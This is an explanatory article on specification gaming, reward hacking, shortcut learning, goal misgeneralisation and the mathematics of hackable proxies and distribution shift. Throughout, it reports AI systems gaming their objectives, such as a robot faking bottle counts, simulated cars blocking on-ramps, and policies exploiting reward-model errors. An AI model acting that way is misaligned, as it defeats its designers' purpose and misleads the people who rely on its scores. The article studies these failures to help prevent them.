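# Specification gaming and the gap between narrow task success and general competence

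## How a system can succeed at its task and still fail

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies an objective as written but defeats its designers' purpose. The term comes from machine learning, mainly reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn a numerical reward. Specification gaming belongs to a wider class of failures in which a system does well on the task it was trained for but turns out to lack the ability or aim that its good score seemed to show.

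Suppose a recycling plant installs a robot arm to lift plastic bottles off a conveyor belt and drop them in a bin. A camera hangs over the bin, and the robot earns one point for every bottle the camera registers there. After a few weeks of practice, the count is high but the bin is nearly empty. The robot has learned to hold one bottle under the camera, pull it away and bring it back, and the camera counts each pass as a new bottle.

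The robot's *policy* is the learned rule that turns what it observes into a movement. The *specification* is what the engineers gave the robot to learn from, and it consists of the one-point reward, the counting rule, and the belt and bin it practised with. The engineers wanted a bin full of plastic, but that goal was not part of the specification. The camera's count is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of what people care about. Proxies are hard to avoid because a reward has to come from something a machine can measure.

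Suppose the engineers fix the counter and retrain the robot, and this time the bin really fills. The robot has still practised only on one plant's rubbish, with its particular mix of bottles and lighting. The situations it trained on, and how often each occurred, make up the *training distribution*. Any difference between this distribution and the situations the robot meets in use is *distribution shift*, and it matters a good deal which part has shifted. Let *x* be what the robot observes and *y* be the right answer, "plastic" or "not plastic".

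In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(*x*), changes, but the right answer for any given input, P(*y*|*x*), stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to label cartoons, where the correct label for a cat is still "cat". The robot would face this kind of shift in a plant with more crushed bottles and worse light.

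In concept shift, the right answer changes. If the recycler stops accepting black trays, a tray that belonged in the recycling bin on Friday belongs in the waste on Monday, though it looks the same. A system could not discover this by getting better at recognising trays. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), a study of methods for estimating how common each class is in a dataset, ranks concept shift as the hardest kind of shift for any system that learns from examples, because the change is not in anything the system has learned from. The system has to learn again, perhaps from newly labelled examples.

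Both kinds of distributional shift occur in recommender systems, which choose what to show people online. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a news outlet whose inflammatory stories drive moderate readers away, which changes who the users are (covariate shift). It also describes readers who find a false story more believable after exposure to it, which changes the same readers' interests (concept shift).

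### Four ways to fail

The robot that waved a bottle at the camera was gaming its specification. Its score was already misleading during training, and anyone could have discovered this by looking in the bin. More varied rubbish would not have helped much, since the trick works with any bottle, but a better objective would have. Real cases are similar. A simulated boat circled for points instead of finishing its race, and a simulated claw hovered between the camera and a ball so that it seemed to be grasping it.

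Finding a better objective is hard, though. If the engineers replace the camera with a scale, the robot may learn to press on the scale. In *Specification gaming*, an article from the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) write that a strong learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss, so getting the objective right can matter more as algorithms improve. They also acknowledge that the same inventiveness is welcome when the specification is right. Their example is Move 37, which surprised human experts when the Go program AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol. They place flipping a block to collect a reward meant for stacking at the other end of the same spectrum, and say they have no objective way to tell such solutions apart.

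A learned shortcut is a different problem, which can arise even when the counter is accurate. If nearly all the plastic in the training plant is clear and nearly all the glass is green, the robot can learn to pick by colour. It then fills the bin with plastic, and does just as well on fresh rubbish from the same plant. But when it moves to a plant that handles clear glass, it fills the bin with glass.

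In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training data and on new data from the same distribution, but fails on data from a different one. In their toy example, a small neural network learned to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars always sat at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, so once the shapes moved, it did no better than guessing. Classifying by shape would have fitted the training pictures equally well, and so would counting white pixels (the moons were smaller), so nothing in the data favoured the rule a person would have chosen.

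The same review describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's rate of pneumonia. A perfect objective would not have prevented this, because the feedback was correct. Geirhos and colleagues doubt that more data alone would solve the problem. Cows mostly stand on grass, so a collection of images a thousand times larger will still mostly show cows on grass. It helps to add examples in which the coincidence does not hold, such as clear glass on the training belt.

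The robot could also have an accurate counter and recognise plastic well, but train in a plant where the bin stands inside a yellow frame. It learns to carry bottles to the frame. At the next plant, a yellow frame surrounds the waste chute, and the robot delivers bottles into the chute without dropping any. This is goal misgeneralisation, whereas freezing or knocking the bottles to the floor would have been a capability failure.

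*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralization as a failure in which a system in a new setting still has the abilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour fits some other goal instead. The system has an ability if it would need only a little tuning to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. The paper calls this definition of ability provisional. It uses "goal" to describe behaviour, without implying any inner desire.

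The distinction between goal misgeneralisation and a shortcut is blurry. The yellow frame is also a shortcut, and the colour-picking robot could be described as a competent collector of clear objects. "Shortcut" refers to the feature a system relied on, while "goal misgeneralisation" refers to what happens afterwards, when the system stays competent but pursues the wrong goal.

The distinction matters when someone tries to fix the system. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) consider a system that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the outcome of an action and one that estimates the reward for that outcome. Better predictions should help the system act more competently in unfamiliar settings. But if the reward estimate is systematically wrong, they can also do harm, because the system becomes better at pursuing the wrong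 goal.

The objective was right in this case too, so improving it would not prevent the failure. More varied training often helps. Shah and colleagues tried it on a game-playing agent that ran to the end of a level when it should have collected a coin, and it fixed the problem. But it is hard to know beforehand what to vary. They imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, when nobody thought of "there is no pandemic" as a feature of the training data. During the pandemic, the assistant keeps booking restaurants for a user who now wants video calls.

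A system can also change the conditions under which its makers measure it. Suppose the robot's score is the share of items it handles correctly. It fumbles crushed bottles and jams the belt so often that workers upstream start removing those bottles by hand. The score then rises, even though the robot is no better than before.

Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distribution shift for a change that a system causes in its own inputs. Their main example is a recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. They do not regard such shifts as bad in themselves. A collision alarm, for example, is meant to prevent the crashes it predicts. They class the harmful kind as a specification problem, because the designers stated the result they wanted but not which means of reaching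 it were acceptable. An objective that ranked every possible means would solve the problem, but they consider writing one intractable in real settings.

Not all of these failures are specification gaming, because some occur even when the reward is correct. In one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned reward by chopping trees in a small grid world, where trees grew back faster when more of them were standing. The reward favoured sustainable chopping from the start. At first the agent was so unskilled that chopping more was always an improvement. As it got better, it cut down every tree in most of its worlds, then earned almost no reward for a long time. More varied training data would be hard to provide here, because there were hardly any bare worlds until the agent created them. The agent eventually learned from experience to leave some trees standing, but in runs where trees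 could not regrow once all were gone, the loss was permanent.

| Failure | Was the score already misleading in training? | Would a perfect objective fix it? | Would more varied data fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Yes | Yes, if anyone could write it | Rarely; the trick tends to work on new data too |
| Learned shortcut | No, though it is a poor guide to other conditions | No; the feedback was correct | Yes, if the variety breaks the coincidence |
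| Goal misgeneralisation | No | No; the objective was correct | Often, if designers foresee what will change |
| System that changes its own situation | Often not at first; it can become so | Sometimes; it would have to rank means as well as results | Partly; some situations do not exist until the system acts |

One cannot always tell from behaviour which row a failure belongs in. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, once gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues offer two explanations. The tuning may have included so few harmful questions that "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless it does harm" earned the same ratings, and the model learned the simpler rule, which would be goal misgeneralisation. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training,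 so they might well have preferred the detailed advice. In that case the feedback was wrong and the model was satisfying a faulty specification. One of the model's developers guessed instead that ratings on such questions were noisy. Shah and colleagues do not decide which explanation is correct.

A second source of confusion is how much the word "specification" covers. Krakovna and colleagues include the choice of training environment. On that reading, the engineers who never moved the yellow frame wrote a bad specification, and the robot at the waste chute is gaming it. It is clearer to consider only the objective. If the reward was right in every situation the robot practised in, the failure is one of generalisation, regardless of who set up the training environment.

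### Goodhart's law and the history of the terms

The problem with proxies was known long before reinforcement learning researchers took it up. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The version most people quote is later and blunter: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

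As stated, Goodhart's law does not explain why the collapse happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

- **Regressional.** The measure equals the goal plus random error, so whoever selects for a high measure also selects for lucky error. If true performance and error both follow bell curves of equal width, a robot that scores ten bottles above average is, on average, only five above it. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure.
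- **Extremal.** Selection pushes the measure into a range where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. A camera that counts well at twenty bottles a minute may count blurs at two hundred.
- **Causal.** Acting on the measure changes the relation. Their example is a planner who places windmills using a model of wind speeds, and builds so many that the windmills slow the wind.
- **Adversarial.** Somebody else, with other goals, responds to the measure. The stock story, possibly a legend, concerns a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras.

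In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between the measure and the goal occur.

Goodhart's law describes specification gaming well, and its causal variant describes the case of the robot whose co-workers made its job easier. The law describes goal misgeneralisation less well, because there the measure was sound but the system learned a different goal that happened to match it during training.

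The current terms are more recent. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a set of small test environments, listed "reward gaming" among its problems and divided those problems into failures of specification and failures of robustness. In April 2018 Victoria Krakovna, who also worked on that paper, published *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a master list of odd behaviours that other people had been collecting separately. She used "specification gaming" for solutions that literally meet the stated objective but fail the designer's intent. She called this a "somewhat vague category" and asked for clear hacks rather than merely mediocre solutions. By the time of the DeepMind article two years later, the list held about sixty examples.

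The term "reward hacking" was in use by 2016. Ngo and colleagues define it as gaining high reward by exploiting a reward function that doesn't match its designer's preferences, which makes it specification gaming within reinforcement learning. "Specification gaming" also covers evolutionary algorithms, which breed programs by a fitness score instead of a reward. In practice, people use the two terms interchangeably. A 2022 conference paper by Skalse and colleagues, *Defining and characterizing reward gaming*, also circulates with "hacking" in place of "gaming" in its title.

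### Skill and general competence

A robot could avoid every one of these failures and still be useless at anything except bottles. The most influential account of what it would be missing comes from the AI researcher François Chollet. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) separates skill at a task from the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and reserves the word "intelligence" for that efficiency. Chollet argues that engineers can push performance on a fixed task about as high as they like, given enough training data or enough of their own knowledge built in. The result then reflects the data and knowledge they supplied as much as how well the system generalises.

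So a score should be reported with what the system started with, how much experience it had, and how far the test departed from that experience. If two robots both sort 95 per cent of items correctly, but one needed ten million practice picks and the other needed fifty, they are equally skilled, but the second is more likely to work well in a plant that is new to both. Chollet also grades generalisation by how unfamiliar the situation is, from new examples of a familiar kind, through unforeseen situations within a broad type of task, to entirely new tasks. He accepts task scores when people want only the specified task done, but they mislead when people expect the system to cope with things its makers did not plan for.

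Chollet built a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to go with the definition. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the later versions, puts the underlying idea as a question in its *ARC-AGI Series*: "how quickly can you learn new skills?"

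*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) grants that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole concept reduces to it. A more radical objection is that there may be no single quantity to measure. Chollet describes this rival to his own view and associates it with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. It holds that a mind is a large collection of special-purpose programs, and that "intelligence" is a name for the collection. If that is right, a robot might learn new grips in an hour but take months to learn to handle new materials, and no single number would describe its ability.

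ARC, too, is a proxy for general competence, and developers now aim for high scores on it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of general intelligence, raises the possibility that ARC measures aptitude for one class of puzzle. Models have come close to the maximum score on the first version. To find out what those scores mean, *PotARCin* (2026) checks whether a model that has inferred a puzzle's rule can also use it in closely related applications.

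The disagreement affects how a buyer should test a robot bound for a new plant. If competence is mostly learning efficiency, the buyer should measure how fast the robot learns something unfamiliar. If competence is a bundle of separate skills, the buyer would learn little from that measurement and would need to test each skill the plant requires. Neither procedure would establish what goal the robot is pursuing. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* observes that Chollet's definition does not depend on whether a system sets its own goals, and a robot that could master any new plant in an afternoon might still be looking for the yellow frame.

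## What mathematics says about proxies and changed conditions

The soundness of a proxy depends partly on behaviour that nobody has seen yet. Suppose a video service compares recommendation policies by how many minutes an average user watches per day, and somebody also knows each policy's true value to users, which in reality nobody does.

| Policy | Minutes watched | True value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 6 |
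| B | 40 | 7 |
| C | 55 | 3 |

When only policies A and B are available, minutes watched looks like a good proxy, because moving from A to B raises both minutes and value. But moving from B to C adds 15 minutes and removes 4 units of value. Even a careful team would have found nothing wrong with the proxy if it had checked before the learning algorithm reached C.

### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), give this situation a formal definition. They call two reward functions *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

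J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Here J₁ and J₂ are the total rewards that a policy earns on average under the two functions. The functions are hackable if some change of policy raises one of these totals and lowers the other. A change that leaves either total the same does not count. Minutes watched and true value are unhackable on the set {A, B} and hackable on {A, B, C}.

Small differences in the true reward can determine whether a proxy is hackable. In a version of the paper's example, a household robot may clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values at 1, 1.5 and 2. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 per room is unhackable, since any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom earns more proxy reward than cleaning the kitchen alone but is worth only 2.5 to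 the owner.

A pair of rewards is trivially unhackable if one of them gives every policy the same value or if both rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues prove that no other unhackable pairs exist on the set of all stochastic policies, which can choose their actions at random with any probabilities. On that set, a proxy is therefore hackable whenever it and the true reward each value some policies above others but their rankings differ.

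Even when minutes and value rank a set of policies in the same order, they can disagree once the service can randomise between those policies. If C is replaced with a policy D that yields 35 minutes and a value of 6.9, both measures put the three policies in the order A, D, B. But the service could also give each user B's recommendations with probability 0.6 and A's otherwise, which averages 36 minutes and a value of 6.6. Switching from D to this mixture gains a minute and loses 0.3 units of value.

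The general proof uses *visit counts*, which measure how often a policy takes each action in each situation. A policy's value is the sum of each count multiplied by the reward for that action, so value is linear in the counts and increases fastest in a single direction for each reward function. When policies can randomise freely, small changes to a policy can move the counts in any direction the environment allows. Unless two reward functions share the same direction of fastest increase, some small change will therefore raise value under one and lower it under the other. Reward functions that do share that direction rank all policies the same way.

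The theorem still holds when bad policies are excluded and only those within any fixed margin of the best score remain. It also holds for policies that nearly always take the same action in a given situation. This is because both sets leave room for small changes to a policy in every direction.

For finite sets of policies, however, such as all deterministic policies in a finite environment, Skalse and colleagues prove that an interesting unhackable proxy always exists. The idea is to change the true reward gradually into one that reverses the order of some pair of policies, stopping when the pair ties, as it must before it reverses. For A, B and C, a proxy that gives 1 for A or B and 0 for C would work. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, any reward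 that ties two different policies ties them all.

The theorem shows that some unhackable proxy exists, but it gives no reason to think that the video service's proxy, minutes watched, is one. Building the proxy in the example required knowing that C was bad.

Skalse and colleagues admit, however, that their definition is very strict. It counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true value, even though training on the proxy is unlikely to find them. Their example is a dishwashing agent that happens to solve climate change. They write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking" and suggest using a learned reward to find a policy in a controlled setting, then validating that policy before deployment. A guarantee of unhackability may also have to be narrow. The result in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) covers only two policies, the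 one that optimises the repaired proxy and a reference policy.

### Objectives that leave something out

Omitting something from an objective can be harmless. If the owner values all three rooms equally, a proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is unhackable. Omissions become a problem when the things left out compete for resources with the things included.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the world as a list of attributes, and the human wants more of each. A shared constraint forces trade-offs between them. The robot receives an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and it maximizes that objective within the constraint.

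Their illustration is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can total at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the service starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16. Shifting resources towards revenue and engagement quality helps at first, and utility reaches 20 when all four attributes are at 5. But the objective keeps rising after that, until revenue and engagement quality are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. Utility is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

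The theorem generalises this. For any level of utility, however low, optimising the incomplete objective eventually takes utility below that level if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. This happens whichever attributes the designers included and whichever route the robot takes.

The result needs several assumptions, and some are easier to accept than others.

- The robot has to push its objective all the way to the limit. A system that stops early may stop near the peak.
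- Moving the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. (Technically, the states that are feasible and have at least a given utility form a compact set.) Diminishing returns are enough to ensure this under mild extra conditions, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the guarantee fails without compactness.
- An omitted attribute must have a very low floor. In the example the floor was zero and the damage was modest.
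- Cutting one attribute must always free something for the others. If users leave when the videos become monotonous, cutting diversity also cuts revenue, and the theorem doesn't apply.
- The human has one consistent utility function, which leaves out users with conflicting preferences.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two remedies work within the model. The first is to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain on the objective is a real gain, though they concede this is hard when nobody can list the attributes. The second is to revise the objective regularly so that it always includes the attributes that give the most utility per unit of the shared constraint. When revenue and engagement quality start at 1 and the other two attributes start at 7, a small increase in revenue uses a seventh as much of the constraint as the same increase in well-being, so the objective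 should include revenue and engagement quality. Once all four attributes reach 5, no further gain is possible, and the designers should stop the robot.

Revision only works if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. If the robot might destroy a great deal of well-being for a little more revenue, the strategy with the best worst-case outcome is to switch it off immediately. Revision also requires the designers to know how much a little more well-being is worth at each point, but they left well-being out of the objective because they couldn't measure it.

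An objective can also go wrong by including something it shouldn't. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a proxy that gives a small reward for an intermediate step toward the real goal. The agent earns a reward of *M* for reaching the goal, then spends a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. It earns *M*/20 per moment for waiting at the intermediate step. If a round trip to the goal takes 100 moments, the average reward is roughly *M*/100 per moment, so the best policy under the proxy is to wait at the intermediate step forever.

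The harm from maximising a proxy depends on how capable the optimiser is. According to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy brings about catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about what people want. The paper also proves a result it calls Goldilocks' law, which states that for any amount of such information, however small, some proxy improves on the present situation if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. Good results from a proxy with a weak optimiser are therefore poor evidence that it will work with a strong one.

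### When a correlated proxy is safe to optimise

Most designers would settle for less than unhackability. They pick a proxy because it correlates with what they want in familiar behaviour. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how this fails, in which a slightly wrong reward scores a language model's three possible answers to a question.

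| Answer | How often the model gives it | Acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The worst answer, answer 3, has the highest reward, even though reward and acceptability correlate strongly (about 0.88) over the model's ordinary answers. A model that learned to maximise the reward would always give answer 3, and average acceptability would fall from 0.74 to 0.40.

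*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on such cases. It starts from a *base policy*, meaning some reasonable existing behaviour, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward in the situations and actions that this policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. The definition excludes proxies that didn't correlate with the true reward under the base policy, as well as mediocre results that still beat the base policy.

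They then prove a lower bound on the true reward. If *r* is the correlation, and gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × [proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) χ²)].

The term χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how much the new policy differs from the base policy in how often it reaches each situation and takes each action there. It is large when the new policy often does things that the base policy rarely did.

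In the example with three answers, suppose training raises answer 1 to 80%, lowers answer 2 to 18% and leaves answer 3 at 2%. Then χ² is about 0.39, and the bound guarantees that acceptability rises by at least 0.36 standard deviations. The actual rise is 0.59. If training instead moves everything to answer 3, χ² is 49. The bound then allows a fall of up to 2.4 standard deviations, and the actual fall is 2.2. The correlation is the same in both cases, but the model moves much further from its old behaviour in the second.

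Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in simulators by subtracting a penalty for such departures from the proxy reward. In one simulator, a few self-driving cars shared a motorway with human drivers. The proxy was average speed, and the true reward was minus the total commuting time. With no penalty, the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway flowed freely, but the cars stuck behind them never arrived, and the true reward fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380. With the penalty, it rose to −1,150, not far from the −930 from training on the true reward.

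Whether a penalty helps depends on what it measures. In a simulator of insulin dosing, penalising changes in the action chosen at each moment gave no improvement over the base policy, because slightly smaller doses added up to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in both the actions and the situations reached did improve on the base policy.

These results are good, but the figures are for the penalty strength that worked best, and a designer who cannot observe the true reward would have trouble picking it. The theorem gives a recommended strength, but computing it requires the correlation *r*, which also depends on the true reward. "Safe" here means only that a policy is no worse than the base policy.

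Developers who tune language models on human ratings already use a penalty of this general kind. They train a *reward model* to predict the ratings, then train the language model to maximize the predicted rating minus a penalty. The penalty is based on KL divergence, another measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this method can fail completely if the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as the size of the error grows.

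Suppose one answer in ten thousand mistakenly receives a score of a million. Making such answers ten times as common adds 900 to the average score but raises the KL divergence from the original model to only about 0.0014, so a penalty on this divergence barely discourages the change. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence while being no more useful than the original model. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to real quality, relaxing the penalty can make the model arbitrarily useful, provided usefulness has no upper limit.

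Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models to find out which case applies. The scores mostly followed a rough bell curve, which suggests light tails, though one set of scores from random text was ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring, but the test measured the distribution of rewards because the errors can't be observed directly, and they doubt that errors are unrelated to quality in practice.

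Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that last assumption. They find that when goal and error both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error, selecting for an extreme score still raises the goal without limit, even if goal and error are related. They call this outcome "benign" because the goal keeps improving even as its correlation with the score falls to zero among the top scorers. A little algebra shows that, under bell curves, the goal rises with selection exactly when its ordinary correlation with the score is positive, so checking that correlation before optimisation would be informative after all.

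In their other case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when the goal is low, and selecting for a high score drives the goal to its minimum. A lighter tail on the error makes the goal fall *faster* in this example, so the outcome depends heavily on how goal and error are linked. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had assumed that goal and error were independent, in which case the outcome depends on how heavy the error's tail is compared with the goal's. Both the tails and the link concern extreme behaviour, and a team that has watched only policies A and B has no data on either.

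### Error in new conditions

All of this keeps the environment fixed. For a change of environment, the standard result is a bound for classifiers from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Leaving aside sampling error, it says

error in new conditions ≤ error in training conditions + ½*d* + λ.

The divergence *d* compares the inputs in the old and new conditions. Any two classifiers that the learner could have produced disagree with each other at some rate in the old conditions and at some rate in the new ones. The divergence is twice the largest difference between those two rates over all such pairs, so it lies between 0 and 2. The term λ, the best joint error, is the lowest sum of old and new error rates that any one of these classifiers achieves.

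Suppose a robot mis-sorts 2% of items in its training plant, the divergence between that plant and a new one is 0.6, and the best joint error is 1%. The bound adds the training error, half the divergence and the best joint error, giving 0.02 + 0.30 + 0.01 = 0.33, so the robot will mis-sort at most 33% of items in the new plant.

The proof compares the robot with the best joint classifier, *h*\*. In the training plant, the two disagree on at most 2% of items, the robot's error rate, plus the error rate of *h*\*. By the definition of *d*, their rate of disagreement can be at most 30 percentage points higher in the new plant. In the new plant, the robot's error rate is at most this rate of disagreement plus the error rate of *h*\*. The error rates of *h*\* in the two plants sum to 1%, so the robot's error rate in the new plant is at most 2 + 30 + 1 = 33%.

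The robot's error rate in the new plant will be at most 33%. It might still be 2%, and we can't tell from the bound where below 33% it will be.

The bound is often too high to be useful. Suppose the new plant has yellow lamps, and one of the classifiers the learner could have produced always tells yellow-lit pictures from white-lit ones. The divergence is then 2, its maximum, and the bound allows an error of 103%. The robot may still sort well under yellow lamps, but the bound has to cover every classifier the learner could have produced, including one that relied on the colour of the light.

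The divergence is harder to estimate. No labels are needed, because one can train a classifier to tell old pictures from new ones and judge the divergence by how well it succeeds. But the full theorem includes a term for sampling error that grows with the richness of the learner's set of classifiers, as measured by its VC dimension. With a VC dimension of 1,000, a million unlabelled pictures from each plant and 95% confidence, this term adds about 68 percentage points to the bound on error. Many neural networks have a far higher VC dimension.

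The best joint error is an even bigger problem, because it depends on the right answers in the new plant, which the buyer doesn't have. If the only difference between the plants is that the new one treats black trays as waste, and black trays make up a fifth of the items in both, then no classifier can have a joint error below 20%, yet unlabelled pictures would show no difference between the plants.

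To do better, one has to assume something about how the two conditions are related, as Ben-David and colleagues say explicitly. Because they assume very little, they can bound the error only relative to the best joint classifier. If the right answer for each picture stays the same, which is called covariate shift, one can give more weight to training examples that resemble the new plant's pictures. This works only if some of the examples do resemble them, and one cannot confirm from unlabelled pictures that the right answers are unchanged.

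Labels from the new plant are more reliable. Ben-David and colleagues analyse training on a weighted mixture of errors from both places. Giving the new plant's errors a weight of 0.9 reduces the maximum gap between the mixed error and the true error in the new plant from 31 percentage points to about 3. If there are only a few new labels, though, this weighting makes the measured error noisier. *Domain Adaptation*, which builds on earlier work by Ben-David's group, extends the approach from right-or-wrong errors to other measures of loss, which would suit a robot that has to predict how hard to grip.

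The bound doesn't cover two kinds of problem, whatever assumptions one makes. It treats the new conditions as fixed, so it doesn't apply to a recommender whose choices change its users. It also counts all mistakes equally, so it cannot show that a rare but serious harm will stay rare.

### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, assume that a system already copes with many shifts in conditions and work out what it must have learned.

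A causal model specifies what influences what, and how strongly. It supports predictions about what happens when somebody intervenes, whereas a table of correlations only records what tends to occur together. The pneumonia classifier that relied on a metal token had learned a real correlation, but a causal model would also have shown that adding the token to a scan doesn't cause pneumonia.

The theorem concerns *regret*, the amount by which a system falls short of the best possible policy in the same conditions. It considers "local" changes to variables, such as fixing a variable at some value or shifting it by a set amount. Suppose a system has zero regret under every local change to every variable that affects its success, and under every random mixture of such changes. Then, for almost all decision problems that meet two further assumptions, the causal model of those variables can be reconstructed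 from the system's choices alone. If the regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate. Its error grows in proportion to the regret, and it may miss weak causal links.

A small example shows how an observer can work out a probability from a robot's choices. The robot has to grip bottles firmly if they are slippery and gently if they aren't, and scores a point for the right choice. A wet belt makes a bottle slippery with some probability *p*, which the observer wants to find. The observer tells the robot that with probability *q* the belt will be wet, and that otherwise somebody will have dried the bottle. The bottle is then slippery with probability *qp*, so a firm grip is the better choice once *qp* passes one half. If the robot switches from gentle to firm at *q* = 0.625, *p* must be 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. The proof repeats this method, working back through the variables.

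The theorem also helps explain why the error bound is so weak. A learner can use labelled examples from one plant to estimate how often each picture goes with each label, but generally can't tell from them whether the label causes the picture's features or the features cause the label. It needs to know which to cope with every shift. Richens and Everitt conclude that learning to handle new conditions contains a hidden problem of causal discovery, which nobody can solve from such data without extra assumptions.

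How much this tells us about real systems depends on the premises. One is that the system is robust to every local change to every relevant variable, including those it can't observe. A robot that has passed fifty tests under altered lighting is far from meeting that requirement. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts would imply some causal knowledge, though a less complete model.

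The theorem also assumes that the system is told which shift has occurred. An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects that real agents have to find this out through their senses. Richens and Everitt reply that coping with a known shift is easier than coping with an unknown one, so any knowledge the easier task requires is also required for the harder one. Their reasoning is valid, but an agent that has to infer the shift from poor sensors will often fall well short of the best policy, and the theorem implies nothing about such an agent.

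The original proof also assumes that the system's decisions don't affect its environment, which fits a classifier but excludes nearly every robot. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this assumption, so the restriction no longer matters much.

Another weakness was the need for low regret in every case. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) instead requires low regret on average over a specified family of tasks, for environments the agent can fully observe. In each task, the agent bets in advance on whether an action will produce a certain result more than *k* times in *n* attempts. To bet well over many attempts, it must have a good idea of the underlying probability, but with a single attempt it needs no accurate model. With 10,000 attempts and an average regret of 2%, the formula puts the average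 error in the reconstructed probabilities at roughly 5 percentage points or less.

Nayebi's version also shows that such results are limited, because tasks only force an agent to learn the distinctions they test. A robot that nobody tested on glass may have learned nothing about glass, and no theorem of this type rules that out.

The Alignment Forum post's second objection is to the phrase "world model". The theorem shows that an outsider can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's choices, but not that the agent contains or uses such a model. This seems right, and Richens and Everitt themselves claim only that the policy is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. The difference may not matter for predicting behaviour, but it does matter to anyone hoping to find the model inside a network.

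The theorem also doesn't show that the agent's aim is good. Regret is relative to a utility function, and that function could be minutes watched. A recommender with low regret on minutes watched across all these shifts would need a detailed causal model of what makes people keep watching. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies for *any* utility function over the same variables. A model that would let a system serve its users well could therefore be used equally well for policy C.

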